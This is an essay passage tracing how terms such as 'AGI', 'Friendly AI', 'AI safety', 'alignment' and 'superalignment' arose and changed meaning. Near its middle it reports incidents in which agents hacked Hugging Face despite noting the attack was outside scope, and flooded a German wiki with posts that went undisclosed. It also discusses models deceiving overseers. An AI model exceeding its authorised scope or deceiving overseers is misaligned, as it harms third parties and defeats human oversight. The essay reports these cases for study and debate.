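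Within days, Altman's own company used the term to launch a product. At a briefing on the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Goertzel tried Astra and told Musser that it did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

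In remarks quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), Brockman also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and pointed out that it was no longer a contractual trigger. Before the April agreement, a declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI would have gone to the expert panel and could have ended its payments to Microsoft. By September 2026, OpenAI could announce an "AGI era" without those consequences.

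"Superintelligence" is now replacing "AGI" in some uses. Zuckerberg named Meta's new AI division after it in 2025. Lawler (2026) reported in *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was calling data centres "superintelligence factories". These executives had a different reason for changing terms. They were worried about public hostility to AI, and the White House had just adopted "Super Intelligence" as its official term. In a YouGov poll that week, 53% of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better name for the technology, and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

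### Why "deep learning" kept its meaning

"Deep learning" refers to a method, so anyone who can see a program's design can check whether it uses a neural network with several layers. People don't agree on how many layers make a network deep, but the disagreement rarely matters. "AGI" refers to a goal, and people began arguing over whether anyone had reached it before they had agreed on a test.

The fact that "AGI" named a goal cannot fully explain why it lost its meaning, because "molecular manufacturing" also named a goal and kept its meaning. But nobody could make much money by claiming to have achieved molecular manufacturing, and such a claim would have been easy to check by inspecting the factory. A company could gain investors, publicity or better contract terms from a claim about AGI that nobody could clearly refute. Companies also had reason to exaggerate about deep learning, but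 those that wanted a grander term could say "AI", which left "deep learning" mostly to engineers.

The early users of "AGI" also had less control over their term than the early users of "deep learning" did. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio led the research that made "deep learning" famous, and their students took it into industry. Goertzel had no comparable influence over OpenAI or Microsoft. Legg helped run a leading laboratory, so the people who introduced "AGI" were not shut out as Drexler was. But one laboratory could not settle what its competitors meant by the term.

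"Superintelligence" is likely to have the same trouble. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman called in November 2026 for AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up. To enforce such limits, the companies would have to agree on how to measure a system's intelligence, which they never did for AGI.

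## From "Friendly AI" to "AI safety" and "alignment"

While Goertzel was looking for a respectable name for building general intelligence, a small group who also expected such machines worried that one might kill everyone. They called this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent loss. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of the community that formed around this worry, counts existential risk among the field's foundational ideas. Between 2000 and about 2017, the group tried one name after another for its field on academics, officials and donors.

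### What "Friendly AI" meant

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Until 2006, the institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to *Timeline of AI safety*. The founders later worked mainly on the dangers of advanced AI, though Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, found it unclear exactly when they changed course.

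The introductory article *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions are "on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity". The capital letter signalled a special meaning, which concerned what the machine did rather than its manners. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described how to design such a mind and analysed how its psychology would probably differ from a human's. "Friendly" was an awkward word because it suggests a human sort of character. One reader later complained that people took it to mean an AI that is your friend, or one that obeys orders.

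The early papers did not sound much like academic work either. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, wherever those wishes agreed. In May, Yudkowsky wrote in the paper that the theory would stay reasonably current until late June, when he planned "to have an unexpected insight", and an update reported that the insight had taken two days.

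Hibbard (2003) already used a plainer phrase in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, which accused the institute of overlooking the role of politics in creating "safe AI".

### Why the Singularity Institute changed its name

The institute changed its own name, which included the word "Singularity", before it replaced the term "Friendly AI". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes too fast to understand. Most people who knew the word associated it with Ray Kurzweil, who expected the event in 2045 and looked forward to it. The astronomer Martin Rees had placed Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe".

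In December 2012 Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded, bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI (2013), researchers had said in its market research that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and had warned that its activities might change. MIRI therefore wanted a name as general as those of the Santa Fe Institute or the Stanford AI Laboratory, and considered it an advantage that the new one revealed so little.

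Supporters discussed the change on LessWrong, a web forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging. In *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, one recalled mentioning the institute in a pub and hearing "ah, Kurzweil!" Another thought "artificial intelligence", the second half of the old name, had been taboo in leading technology circles since 1992. A third said the new name sounded more technical but described "the same people, doing the same things".

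That last comment was only partly right. MIRI had also handed its rationality training to a separate organisation, and MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) described a recent shift from "movement-building" to technical research. Luke Muehlhauser had become executive director in 2011, and *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reports that people credit his leadership with making MIRI more professional and improving its reputation with donors. Nobody can separate the effect of the new name from the effects of these other changes.

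MIRI's name probably mattered little to its largest later donor, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which knew the organization well. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Open Philanthropy's future head, Holden Karnofsky, had met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky in October 2013 to ask about their plans. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Karnofsky opened by saying that he and two colleagues at the meeting, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, often thought MIRI had a bad strategy.

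### The search for a replacement for "Friendly AI"

MIRI now had a sober name, but it still called its subject "Friendly AI". Muehlhauser thought this sounded "a bit whimsical for a serious research program" and might suggest that MIRI was trying to build C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*. He considered other terms in *Some alternatives to “Friendly AI”* (Muehlhauser, 2014).

| Name | What he liked | What worried him |
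|---|---|---|
| "AGI safety" | Easy to understand; governments like to say they are keeping the public safe | Researchers might call it impossible |
| "High-assurance AGI" | Engineers already use "high-assurance" for the software in autopilots and Mars rovers | Nobody would believe that anyone could give such assurance about an AGI |
| "AGI control" | Containing a machine sounds feasible | It might seem to deny conscious machines any rights |
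| "Ethical AGI" | Nothing | It sounds like philosophy and makes choosing the goals seem like most of the work |
| "Beneficial AGI" | Better than "ethical" | It doesn't sound like mathematics or engineering |

He called "AGI safety" his "least-disliked term", and was willing to say "AI safety" to people who did not know what AGI was.

A commenter named Toby, who discussed the risks of AGI with parts of the British government, called "Friendly AI" an "albatross around our necks". He could never use the term with officials without undermining his case. This is one person's experience, but it is the most direct evidence that the old name made people less willing to listen to the group.

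Another commenter, evidently Yudkowsky, objected to the word "safe". He thought MIRI's supporters, mostly technology enthusiasts, would hear it as a word their enemies used to demand unlimited spending on tiny risks, as the supporters believed had happened with nuclear power and genetically modified food. He also thought "safe AI" misdescribed the work because it suggested adding a part to an otherwise finished machine to stop it from hurting people. He believed nearly all self-improving machines would be indifferent to human life, so the builders would have to get the goals right from the beginning. He defended "Friendly AI" because it was meant "to just not sound like anything, more or less".

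Muehlhauser replied that most of these objections applied to "safe AGI", not "AGI safety". The security expert Bruce Schneier might never endorse "safe computing", but he is happy to work in "computer security", because the field's name implies only that people are trying to achieve some reasonable level of security. Muehlhauser also thought Yudkowsky had the wrong audience in mind. MIRI most needed brilliant researchers, and "a whimsical home-brewed term" made it harder to attract them. Once they accepted AGI safety as a subject, he could explain why patching a finished machine would not be enough.

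Safety already had a good reputation among the people he wanted to reach. Engineers design train controls and autopilots to be safe from the start, and nobody thinks they oppose trains or aircraft. AI researchers were already writing about "safe reinforcement learning" (reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error) without offending their colleagues. "Friendly AI" had no such reputation, so MIRI had to explain the problem and also persuade researchers to respect it.

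### Where "aligned" came from

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had written the standard AI textbook with Norvig, was also looking for a new name in 2014. Neither he nor MIRI liked "the control problem", the term Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom used that year in *Superintelligence*. MIRI staff later recalled that Russell proposed "the alignment problem" in conversation. He used the phrase "the value alignment problem" in an essay in November 2014.

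MIRI first used the new word publicly in a research agenda of December 2014, where it called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if the system "reliably pursues beneficial goals". This order of events fits the usual view that the word came from Russell, but it doesn't settle whether MIRI took it from the conversation or the essay. Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter had already used "value alignment" in a 2002 conference paper, but few researchers cited it.

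Yudkowsky preferred "alignment" to "safety" for much the same reason he had defended "Friendly AI". *AI alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2015), a reference page first published in March 2015, described the problem as creating intelligent systems "such that running them is a good idea". A later version explained that "alignment" was meant to suggest pointing an AI in a direction, as engineers point a rocket. To Yudkowsky, "control" sounded as if the rocket were already heading the wrong way and somebody had to wrestle with it. He thought "safety" made the problem sound separable from building the machine, whereas engineers have no special theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that don't fall down.

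The older names stayed in use for a while. In a LessWrong discussion of *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a defender of the agenda wrote about "FAI research", short for Friendly AI. In June 2015 Nate Soares, who had just succeeded Muehlhauser, introduced himself on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. He said that MIRI studied "technical problems of long-term AI safety". People around MIRI used at least three names within about half a year, a little like the nanotechnology executives who picked a label to suit the listener. Russell and MIRI also meant different things by "Friendly AI", and they carried the difference over into "alignment".

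### The open letter and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity concerned with existential risk, held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter that many leading AI researchers signed. The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and its attached research priorities covered unemployment and the legal liability of self-driving cars as well as the control of very capable machines. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million, and that July it awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects. The organisers used "robust and beneficial" in the letter's title rather than "AI safety", and this description was broad enough that people who disagreed about extinction could sign.

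The next important document was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Amodei, Steinhardt, Chris Olah and three others. Amodei and Steinhardt had both questioned MIRI's strategy at the 2013 meeting. The paper concerned accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. Its main example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because its instructions did not mention vases, or stop itself from seeing messes because its designers had rewarded it for not seeing any. Readers could agree that these faults were a problem without believing in much more capable machines, where the same faults could be disastrous.

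In a later recorded conversation between Anthropic's co-founders, Amodei said that people usually discussed AI safety in an abstruse way and that he and Olah wanted the paper to connect it to the machine learning of the time. Olah called the paper "almost a kind of political project". They collected problems that people already agreed were reasonable, many from existing literature, and recruited credible authors from several institutions. Olah talked to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing the paper. He no longer thinks the problems they chose were quite the right ones, but he considers the paper important for establishing that there was something real to work on.

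Laboratories also began to use the name for their teams. Amodei started a safety team at OpenAI, and its work soon included some of the company's research on scaling, the study of how models improve as they get bigger. The team did this research because it thought people would not take safety seriously without forecasts of how capable AI would become. The research also helped OpenAI build more powerful models, so within a few years some of the work on making AI more capable was being called safety work.

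### Krueger's account of "AI safety"

The AI researcher David Krueger, who belongs to the community concerned about existential risk, traces the history of these terms in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*. He thinks the community adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make its work on existential risk look legitimate by grouping it with problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. This partly succeeded, but the term then covered so much that it no longer identified people who worried about extinction, so they began to say "AI existential safety".

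Muehlhauser's and Olah's statements support Krueger's account of the motive. Muehlhauser wanted a word that researchers and officials would accept, and Olah wanted a list of problems that colleagues would find reasonable. Neither describes a plan to hide existential risk, and Muehlhauser meant to explain it once he had people's attention.

Krueger's main evidence of dilution comes from the British government's AI Security Institute, where he and Yarin Gal were both founding research directors. Gal described himself as working on AI safety but not on "AI existential safety". One colleague's description of himself is weak evidence. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give some reason to doubt that the broad meaning ever fully took over. They argue that defining "AI safety" simply as any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI conflicts with how researchers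 in the field talk, since they tend to describe their goal as preventing catastrophe. Krueger himself says that people now use "AI safety" as shorthand for existential safety again, although it also covers a larger set of concerns.

MIRI was writing "aligned" in December 2014, before the open letter and well before the example of the robot and the vase, so people can't have invented "alignment" because "AI safety" had become too vague. Krueger dates the two terms to "around the same time", and he describes "AI existential safety", not "alignment", as the answer to dilution. He helped to popularise that phrase through a 2020 report with Andrew Critch, so he is partly telling the history of his own term.

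Dilution of "AI safety" may still have helped "alignment" spread once the term existed. Krueger wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "AI safety" had been the usual term until recently, but that "AI alignment" was now more popular and more specific to existential risk. Between 2016 and 2018 Paul Christiano, another author of "Concrete Problems", renamed his blog from "AI Control" to "AI Alignment", and a newsletter and a research forum with "alignment" in their titles followed in 2018. This order of events is consistent with people leaving a diluted term, but MIRI was also promoting "alignment" to them directly. One of its staff had suggested the word to Christiano by email as a replacement for "control", not "safety".

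#### What else was changing

The claim that a better name won acceptance for the field is much harder to test, because several other developments from 2014 to 2017 would have made it grow anyway.

*Superintelligence*, by an Oxford philosopher, gathered the arguments about existential risk in one place, and Bill Gates and Musk praised it. Burden thinks the publicity may have contributed to the rapid growth in research and funding that followed. The book's own terms were "superintelligence" and "the control problem", so its readers did not need the phrase "AI safety" to take the subject seriously.

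AI was also improving quickly. After 2012, neural networks learned to play most of a set of Atari games at a human level, and in 2016 one beat a champion at Go. In the Anthropic conversation, one co-founder recalled that AI researchers had seemed "psychologically damaged by the AI winter", so that ambitious ideas felt forbidden. Researchers had to believe very powerful AI was possible before they could worry about it, and the games gave them a reason to believe it, which no choice of words could have done. But Amodei thought the field did not get over its caution until about 2022, six years after "Concrete Problems".

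The field also gained new donors. Its main early funders had been the technology investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, but much larger sums followed. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016, and in 2017 it granted $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. MIRI also received donations that year from people who had become rich from rising cryptocurrency prices, which had nothing to do with the field's terminology.

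Research on existential risk did not become an ordinary academic specialism when it gained a more respectable name. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about this risk built much of their intellectual community outside universities, through forums, career advice and prize competitions.

Dropping "Friendly" seems to have mattered more than choosing "safety" to replace it. The new vocabulary let Toby talk to officials without embarrassment, and it let Olah ask 20 colleagues to support a paper about safety, where a paper about Friendly AI would probably have got a cooler reception. But several other names worked equally well. The 2015 letter attracted its signatures with "robust and beneficial", and Russell named the research centre he opened at Berkeley in 2016 the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

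## How "alignment" came to have several meanings, and the names proposed in its place

"Alignment" caught on where "Friendly AI" had not, and people with different aims were soon using it. By 2022 it could refer to keeping a superhuman machine from killing everyone or to stopping a chatbot from being rude. Some of its early users thought others had taken the word from them, and they looked for a new one.

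### Good outcomes from advanced AI

By January 2017, Yudkowsky was defining AI alignment on his reference page as how to develop very advanced machines "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". He meant the term to cover the whole field, including debates over how quickly an AI might gain new abilities. In a later version, he and other editors explained that "good" was a placeholder for complicated ideas that people were still arguing about. Whether a piece of research counted as alignment therefore depended on whether it would eventually help, which nobody could know in advance.

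Christiano also once used the term broadly. His *AI alignment topics*, an undated offer of research funding, defined alignment as "building AI systems which robustly advance human interests", although he aimed the money at existential risk.

### Trying to do what the operator wants

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, April 2018) proposed a much narrower meaning, in which an AI is aligned with its operator if it "is trying to do" what the operator wants. Christiano compared such an AI to a human assistant who is doing their best. An assistant who buys apples because they think their employer likes apples is aligned even if the employer prefers oranges. Learning of this preference would make them a better assistant but not a more aligned one, because alignment in this sense concerns their motives, not their knowledge or ability.

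Christiano's definition left out the question of what an AI ought to do. He thought the problems he was excluding were much less urgent and probably needed different techniques. The definition also left out locking a dangerous machine in a box, which would help with the "control problem" but would not change what the machine was trying to do.

Christiano admitted that his definition was "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what it means for a program to try to do something, and this may not be what its developers trained it to do. Similarly, evolution optimised humans for reproduction, but people do not spend their lives trying to have as many descendants as possible.

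By December 2021, when he appeared on the podcast AXRP, Christiano was using "intent alignment" as the more specific name. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on how training data shapes AI models, still uses his definition and treats alignment as one part of AI safety.

### Following instructions politely

The word's third meaning came from a practical problem with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026), Krueger explains that GPT-3 did not follow instructions because its developers had only trained it to predict the next word of internet text. To get it to translate "apple" into French, the user had to give it a pattern to continue, such as a list of fruits with their French names.

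Developers then trained models on people's judgements of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The models could already do many tasks, and the training got them to do those tasks when asked. Krueger recalls that most AI researchers had not been thinking about the alignment problem, and that many doubted it was real or thought it silly to talk about a machine's goals. The problem very quickly became central to making a usable product.

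OpenAI described this kind of training in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a successor to GPT-3. The paper said that language models could produce text that was "untruthful, toxic, or simply not helpful to the user" and so were "not aligned with their users". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) quote this passage in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* and class its use of "aligned" as a form of "task reliability", in which an AI is aligned if it does what people want. A model that invents a reference while trying to find a real one is misaligned in this sense, but Christiano would say it had only made a mistake.

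Jha and colleagues also describe a social meaning, "social judiciousness", under which a system is misaligned if it creates or worsens harmful trends in society. A video recommender might win as many clicks as its designers hoped for and still be misaligned because it polarises its viewers.

### An obedient model with a harmful owner

Suppose the owner of a chemical plant has polluted a river and asks a language model to write reports that hide the pollution from inspectors. The table applies the first three meanings to three things the model might do.

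| What the model does | Good outcomes | Intent alignment with the owner | Product meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes convincing false reports | Misaligned | Aligned | Depends whether the owner's or the developer's wishes count |
| Politely refuses | Aligned | Misaligned | Aligned, if the developer wants it to refuse |
| Tries to write convincing reports but leaves in a figure that exposes the owner | Good result by accident | Aligned | Misaligned |

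The obedient model in the first row is intent-aligned by Christiano's definition. He knew of such cases and considered what an AI should do a separate problem. The refusing model could also be intent-aligned, but with its developer instead of the owner, so calling a model "aligned" means little without specifying with whom.

The product meaning is hard to apply to the first row because the false reports help the user, and the InstructGPT paper objected to both unhelpful and untruthful text. In practice the developer decides, so one company can train its model to refuse, another can train its model to obey, and both can call the result aligned.

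The third row shows a difficulty with judging alignment by results. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that a harmful outcome alone doesn't prove that a system was misaligned. He imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its developers might reasonably have considered this aligned with their intentions, but if transformers later caused terrible harm, anyone judging by results would have to call the old system misaligned. He recommends fixing the target in advance, as courts do when they judge negligence by what a person could have known at the time.

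The choice of meaning can also affect which research looks worthwhile. Getting a model to make fewer false statements is progress if the goal is reliability, and it may also limit misinformation. Jha and colleagues point out that people worried about an AI takeover might object to the same work, since a model that understands its situation better may also be better at deceiving its overseers. They accept that some projects suit several meanings. Filtering the training data, for example, might help prevent both a takeover and social harm without much reducing the abilities that make a model reliable. But they think the conflicts are real, and they cite the European Union's AI Act as an example of the practical risk. The act refers to "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing the meanings, although checking a model for demographic bias requires quite different methods from checking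 whether it can copy itself.

### The dispute over whether anyone took the word

People worried about extinction complained that "alignment" used to mean preventing AI from killing everyone, but that companies now used it for making their products obedient and inoffensive. In a 2022 argument on LessWrong, one of them said that getting a GPT model to understand and follow instructions better was ordinary work on its capabilities, even if OpenAI called it alignment.

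Christiano replied that the word had never had the meaning they were defending. He said their community had defined its terms badly from the start and had built disputed claims about the world into the definitions. His main example was Yudkowsky's use of "good outcomes" to define alignment. Under that definition, someone who believes that only the control of superintelligence will affect the long-term future can conclude that only research on superintelligence is alignment, while someone who believes that fair hiring software will improve the future can include that too. The definition could even include work on making AI more capable, if that improved the odds of a good outcome. Christiano thought researchers should say which problem they were working on and argue separately that it was important.

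The dated definitions mostly support Christiano, because a machine could fall short of all of them without killing anybody. In 2014 Russell wanted machines to have human values and MIRI wanted them to pursue beneficial goals. Yudkowsky's page referred to good outcomes.

Sociologists have also used the word. Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* points to a close parallel in a 1976 paper by Randall Stokes and John Hewitt, who wrote about "misalignment" between what people do and what their culture expects of them.

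The complaint is better supported as a claim about what people usually discussed than about how they defined the word. MIRI and Yudkowsky limited their definitions to machines smarter than people, or at least very advanced ones. Jha and colleagues trace the phrase "AI alignment" to research on preventing an AI takeover in about 2016, slightly later than Yudkowsky's page, and find that academics and companies began using it in about 2018. In the LessWrong argument, the person complaining eventually took a position that seems right. They conceded that "alignment" had never referred only to existential risk, but maintained that on that forum it had usually been mainly about that risk.

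Christiano said in 2022 that he had tried to use the word consistently for six years, but in a postscript to his 2018 definition he wrote that he had originally used "the alignment problem" for building systems that share human values. In another discussion, he argued that Yudkowsky's broad definition was more recent than his own, then withdrew the point when someone showed him that Yudkowsky's definition had been on the page by January 2017. A critic in that discussion thought Christiano had caused much of the confusion by giving a familiar term a narrower meaning.

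Krueger takes a position between the two sides. He says researchers coined "alignment" to name the hard technical problem in existential safety, which is how to make an AI that people can safely trust with power. But he says that even before the word became popular, people also used it for the community worried about extinction, its overall aim, and any technical work that served that aim. This supports Christiano's charge that the community was careless, even though Krueger thinks the word had a clear purpose.

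Dilution therefore describes this history better than capture. The early users of "alignment" had never agreed on a meaning that OpenAI could take from them, and nobody defined their problem out of the field, as American officials did with Drexler's. They did lose their influence over how most people understood the word, and OpenAI had a far larger audience than MIRI.

Some of OpenAI's work also counted as alignment by Christiano's definition. He said he would call training an improvement in capability if it taught a model to understand instructions, but alignment if the model already understood them and learned to follow them. Krueger's account of GPT-3 is closer to the second case.

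Christiano was more worried about stigma. In *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, Casper quotes Christiano's fear that companies would use alignment to train "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems". If companies presented these systems as alignment's great successes, annoyed customers might turn against the whole idea. Casper disputed other parts of Christiano's argument but agreed with him about this.

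### The proposed replacements

#### "AI notkilleveryoneism"

The bluntest suggestion was "AI notkilleveryoneism". According to AISafety.info's *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control*, Yudkowsky and others used it facetiously because every other term tended to drift towards smaller risks. The site's example is a Senate hearing at which Richard Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested he might have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

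The name "notkilleveryoneism" is hard to mistake for a concern about jobs or manners. *Response to nostalgebraist* defends it by arguing that people can want to stay alive without accepting longtermism, the view that the distant future matters enormously. Christiano was also sympathetic to the name, though he usually described the goal in a longer phrase.

The name "notkilleveryoneism" spread as a joke among people who already shared the worry. A post on MIRI's website (2023) referred to an "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem", keeping the old word in parentheses. One member of the AI Alignment Forum wanted to rename the forum after notkilleveryoneism, but with a version that was easier to say. The name is probably too informal for a university to use in a job title.

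#### "AI existential safety"

Krueger wanted to keep "alignment" for Christiano's narrow problem and use "AI existential safety" ("x-safety" for short) for the overall aim of preventing extinction and for the community that shared it. Treating the two as the same suggested that aligning AI with somebody's intentions would be enough to prevent extinction.

Krueger gives several reasons why alignment would not be enough to prevent disaster. AI systems might be perfectly aligned with companies that care about profit and not people, or a small group might use obedient machines to stage a coup. A name that refers to disaster leaves room for research on these possibilities, while "alignment" directs attention to the machine's motives.

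"AI existential safety" has had some success. Christiano thought it a reasonable term, and AISafety.info reports that people sometimes use it for risks on the scale of human extinction. But "existential risk" also includes disasters that humanity survives with its prospects ruined, so the name covers more than extinction. People also tend to shorten it to "AI safety", which brings back the ambiguity Krueger was trying to avoid.

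#### "AGI safety"

In 2014 Muehlhauser called "AGI safety" the term he disliked least. *Branding*, a later forum post, made a new case for it, arguing that engineers, politicians and military leaders already knew and liked the word "safety", whereas "alignment" meant nothing to people hearing it for the first time. "AGI safety" would also cover work that was not alignment, such as keeping a machine in a box or giving it only limited tasks. The post added that "value alignment" was easy to misread. For example, love is a human value, but people presumably want an AI to help them find love, not to fall in love itself.

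"AGI safety" does not settle the case of the harmful owner either. One researcher who uses the term says that if an evil person deliberately used an AGI to kill everyone, that would still count as successful AGI safety. He admits this sounds odd, but compares it with nuclear weapons safety, which aims to prevent accidents and unauthorised launches, not to stop a government from using its weapons on purpose. The meaning of "AGI" has also become so unclear that the term does little to narrow "safety".

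#### "Aimability" and "goalcraft"

A LessWrong contributor proposed dividing the subject into "aimability", meaning getting an AI to do what its creator or user intends, good or bad, and "goalcraft", meaning working out which goals lead to the best results. In the contributor's informal Twitter polls, people had split fairly evenly over which of these "alignment" meant. The polls suggest that even interested readers disagreed, though a sample of one person's followers reveals little about researchers in general.

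The contributor compared "alignment" to a single field of "Gud Car Studies" for both engine designers and satellite navigation programmers, though designing an engine has little to do with choosing where to drive. Aimability attracted most of the technical work because researchers could show progress on it, and the separate word "goalcraft" was meant to keep them from neglecting the choice of goals.

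The chemical plant example shows that the distinction is useful, since the obedient model has excellent aimability and terrible goals. But Jha and colleagues list varieties of alignment from "thick" to "decolonial" without mentioning either word. Researchers could already make the distinction with "intent alignment" and "value alignment", which kept a word their readers knew.

#### "Superalignment"

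OpenAI could publicise a new term much more widely than a forum contributor. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They asked how people could ensure that "AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent", and hoped to solve the core technical problems in four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

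The prefix "super" distinguished this problem from the alignment work OpenAI was already doing on its products. Human feedback depends on people being able to judge a model's answers, and OpenAI expected that people could not reliably judge systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI, which had helped to popularise the product meaning of "alignment", therefore needed another word for the problem that had first concerned MIRI. The new term still referred to following human intent, but did not specify whose.

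The announcement drew attention to the team but did not guarantee its resources. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that half a dozen sources familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to 20% of the computing power. One said OpenAI had never made clear how to calculate the share, so it might have meant 5% a year for four years or almost nothing until the fourth. Krueger still uses "superalignment" as a heading for the concern that current methods will fail on much smarter systems.

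None of these names has displaced "alignment", though most are clearer. Drexler's group had a similar experience with its precise substitutes for "nanotechnology". Even MIRI still uses "alignment". A 2026 statement that Großmann quotes calls for a halt to AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved".

### What laboratories now call misaligned

AI companies now apply the word to problems of very different seriousness. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using AI models to search old ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood got worse, then asking whether ChatGPT had done anything "misaligned" to cause it. Großmann cites an investigation in which METR, which evaluates AI models, used the term "misalignment incident" for an attack by OpenAI's agents, who hacked the AI company Hugging Face. One agent had noted that the attack was "outside intended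 scope" but continued because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing the same.

"Misalignment" is also becoming a category for reporting incidents. In September 2026, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German software wiki. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted that European rules did not clearly cover misalignment that causes neither a security incident nor measurable harm.

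Großmann finds that OpenAI and METR now count unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour as misalignment, whether or not it does any harm. This use is closer to Christiano's than to Yudkowsky's. An investigator can check an agent's actions against its instructions without first deciding what would be good for humanity. "Misaligned" is easier to apply than "aligned", because one clear violation is enough to call a system misaligned, but no number of good answers can prove that it will always behave as intended.

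### When "aligned" is easier to claim than "safe"

Yudkowsky preferred "alignment" to "safety". Krueger now considers "alignment" the more dangerous word, and lists several loose uses of it that all make the situation seem better than it is.

His main complaint is that people confuse making an AI aligned with being able to tell whether it is. He calls the second problem the assurance problem and thinks it may be much harder, because developers train a model by trial and error and cannot read its goals in the code. He argues that when a company says a model is aligned, it means only that the model seems aligned to the company's own researchers. People also talk about "solving" alignment as if it were all or nothing, although every existing model sometimes misbehaves and nobody knows how much misbehaviour would be acceptable in a more powerful one.

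A company can call a product aligned after showing that it usually does what the company intended, but to call it safe, the company has to consider what happens when people use it, including people like the owner of the chemical plant. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) make the related argument that "alignment" suggests moral harmony between machines and people to the public, while researchers usually measure something much narrower, such as how well a model satisfies recorded preferences. A developer can benefit from the public's impression and retreat to the narrower meaning when someone objects. They point out that programmers used to call unintended behaviour a bug, a word without this moral suggestion.

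LaCroix and colleagues do not claim that developers are necessarily trying to deceive anyone. Neither they nor Krueger present a test of what readers understand by "alignment". Their case is plausible because the word's everyday and technical meanings clearly differ, but it doesn't show how many people the difference has misled.

Some audiences may also like "safety" less than "alignment". In the replies to *Branding*, one person passed on a friend's report from Washington that military leaders distinctly disliked the word "safety". Another joked that they might prefer "alignment" because it could mean "safe for everyone except our targets". A third suggested that they accepted "safety" when it meant handling a gun properly and objected only when it sounded like banning guns. The report is second-hand, and the post's author replied that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, already had programmes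 called Safe Genes and Safe Documents.

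## "AI ethics": charges of corporate misuse and the division from AI safety

While some researchers were choosing between "safety" and "alignment" as names for work on dangerous future machines, others were studying harm that software was already causing. Their research and advocacy on fairness, accountability, rights and power became known as "AI ethics". Companies adopted the name so readily that some of the people it seemed to describe no longer wanted to use it.

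### The rush to publish principles

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that an algorithm used in American criminal courts wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. Two years later journalists revealed that the firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from millions of Facebook users without their permission, and that Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Public anger at technology companies grew quickly, and Oxford Dictionaries shortlisted "techlash" for its 2018 word of the year.

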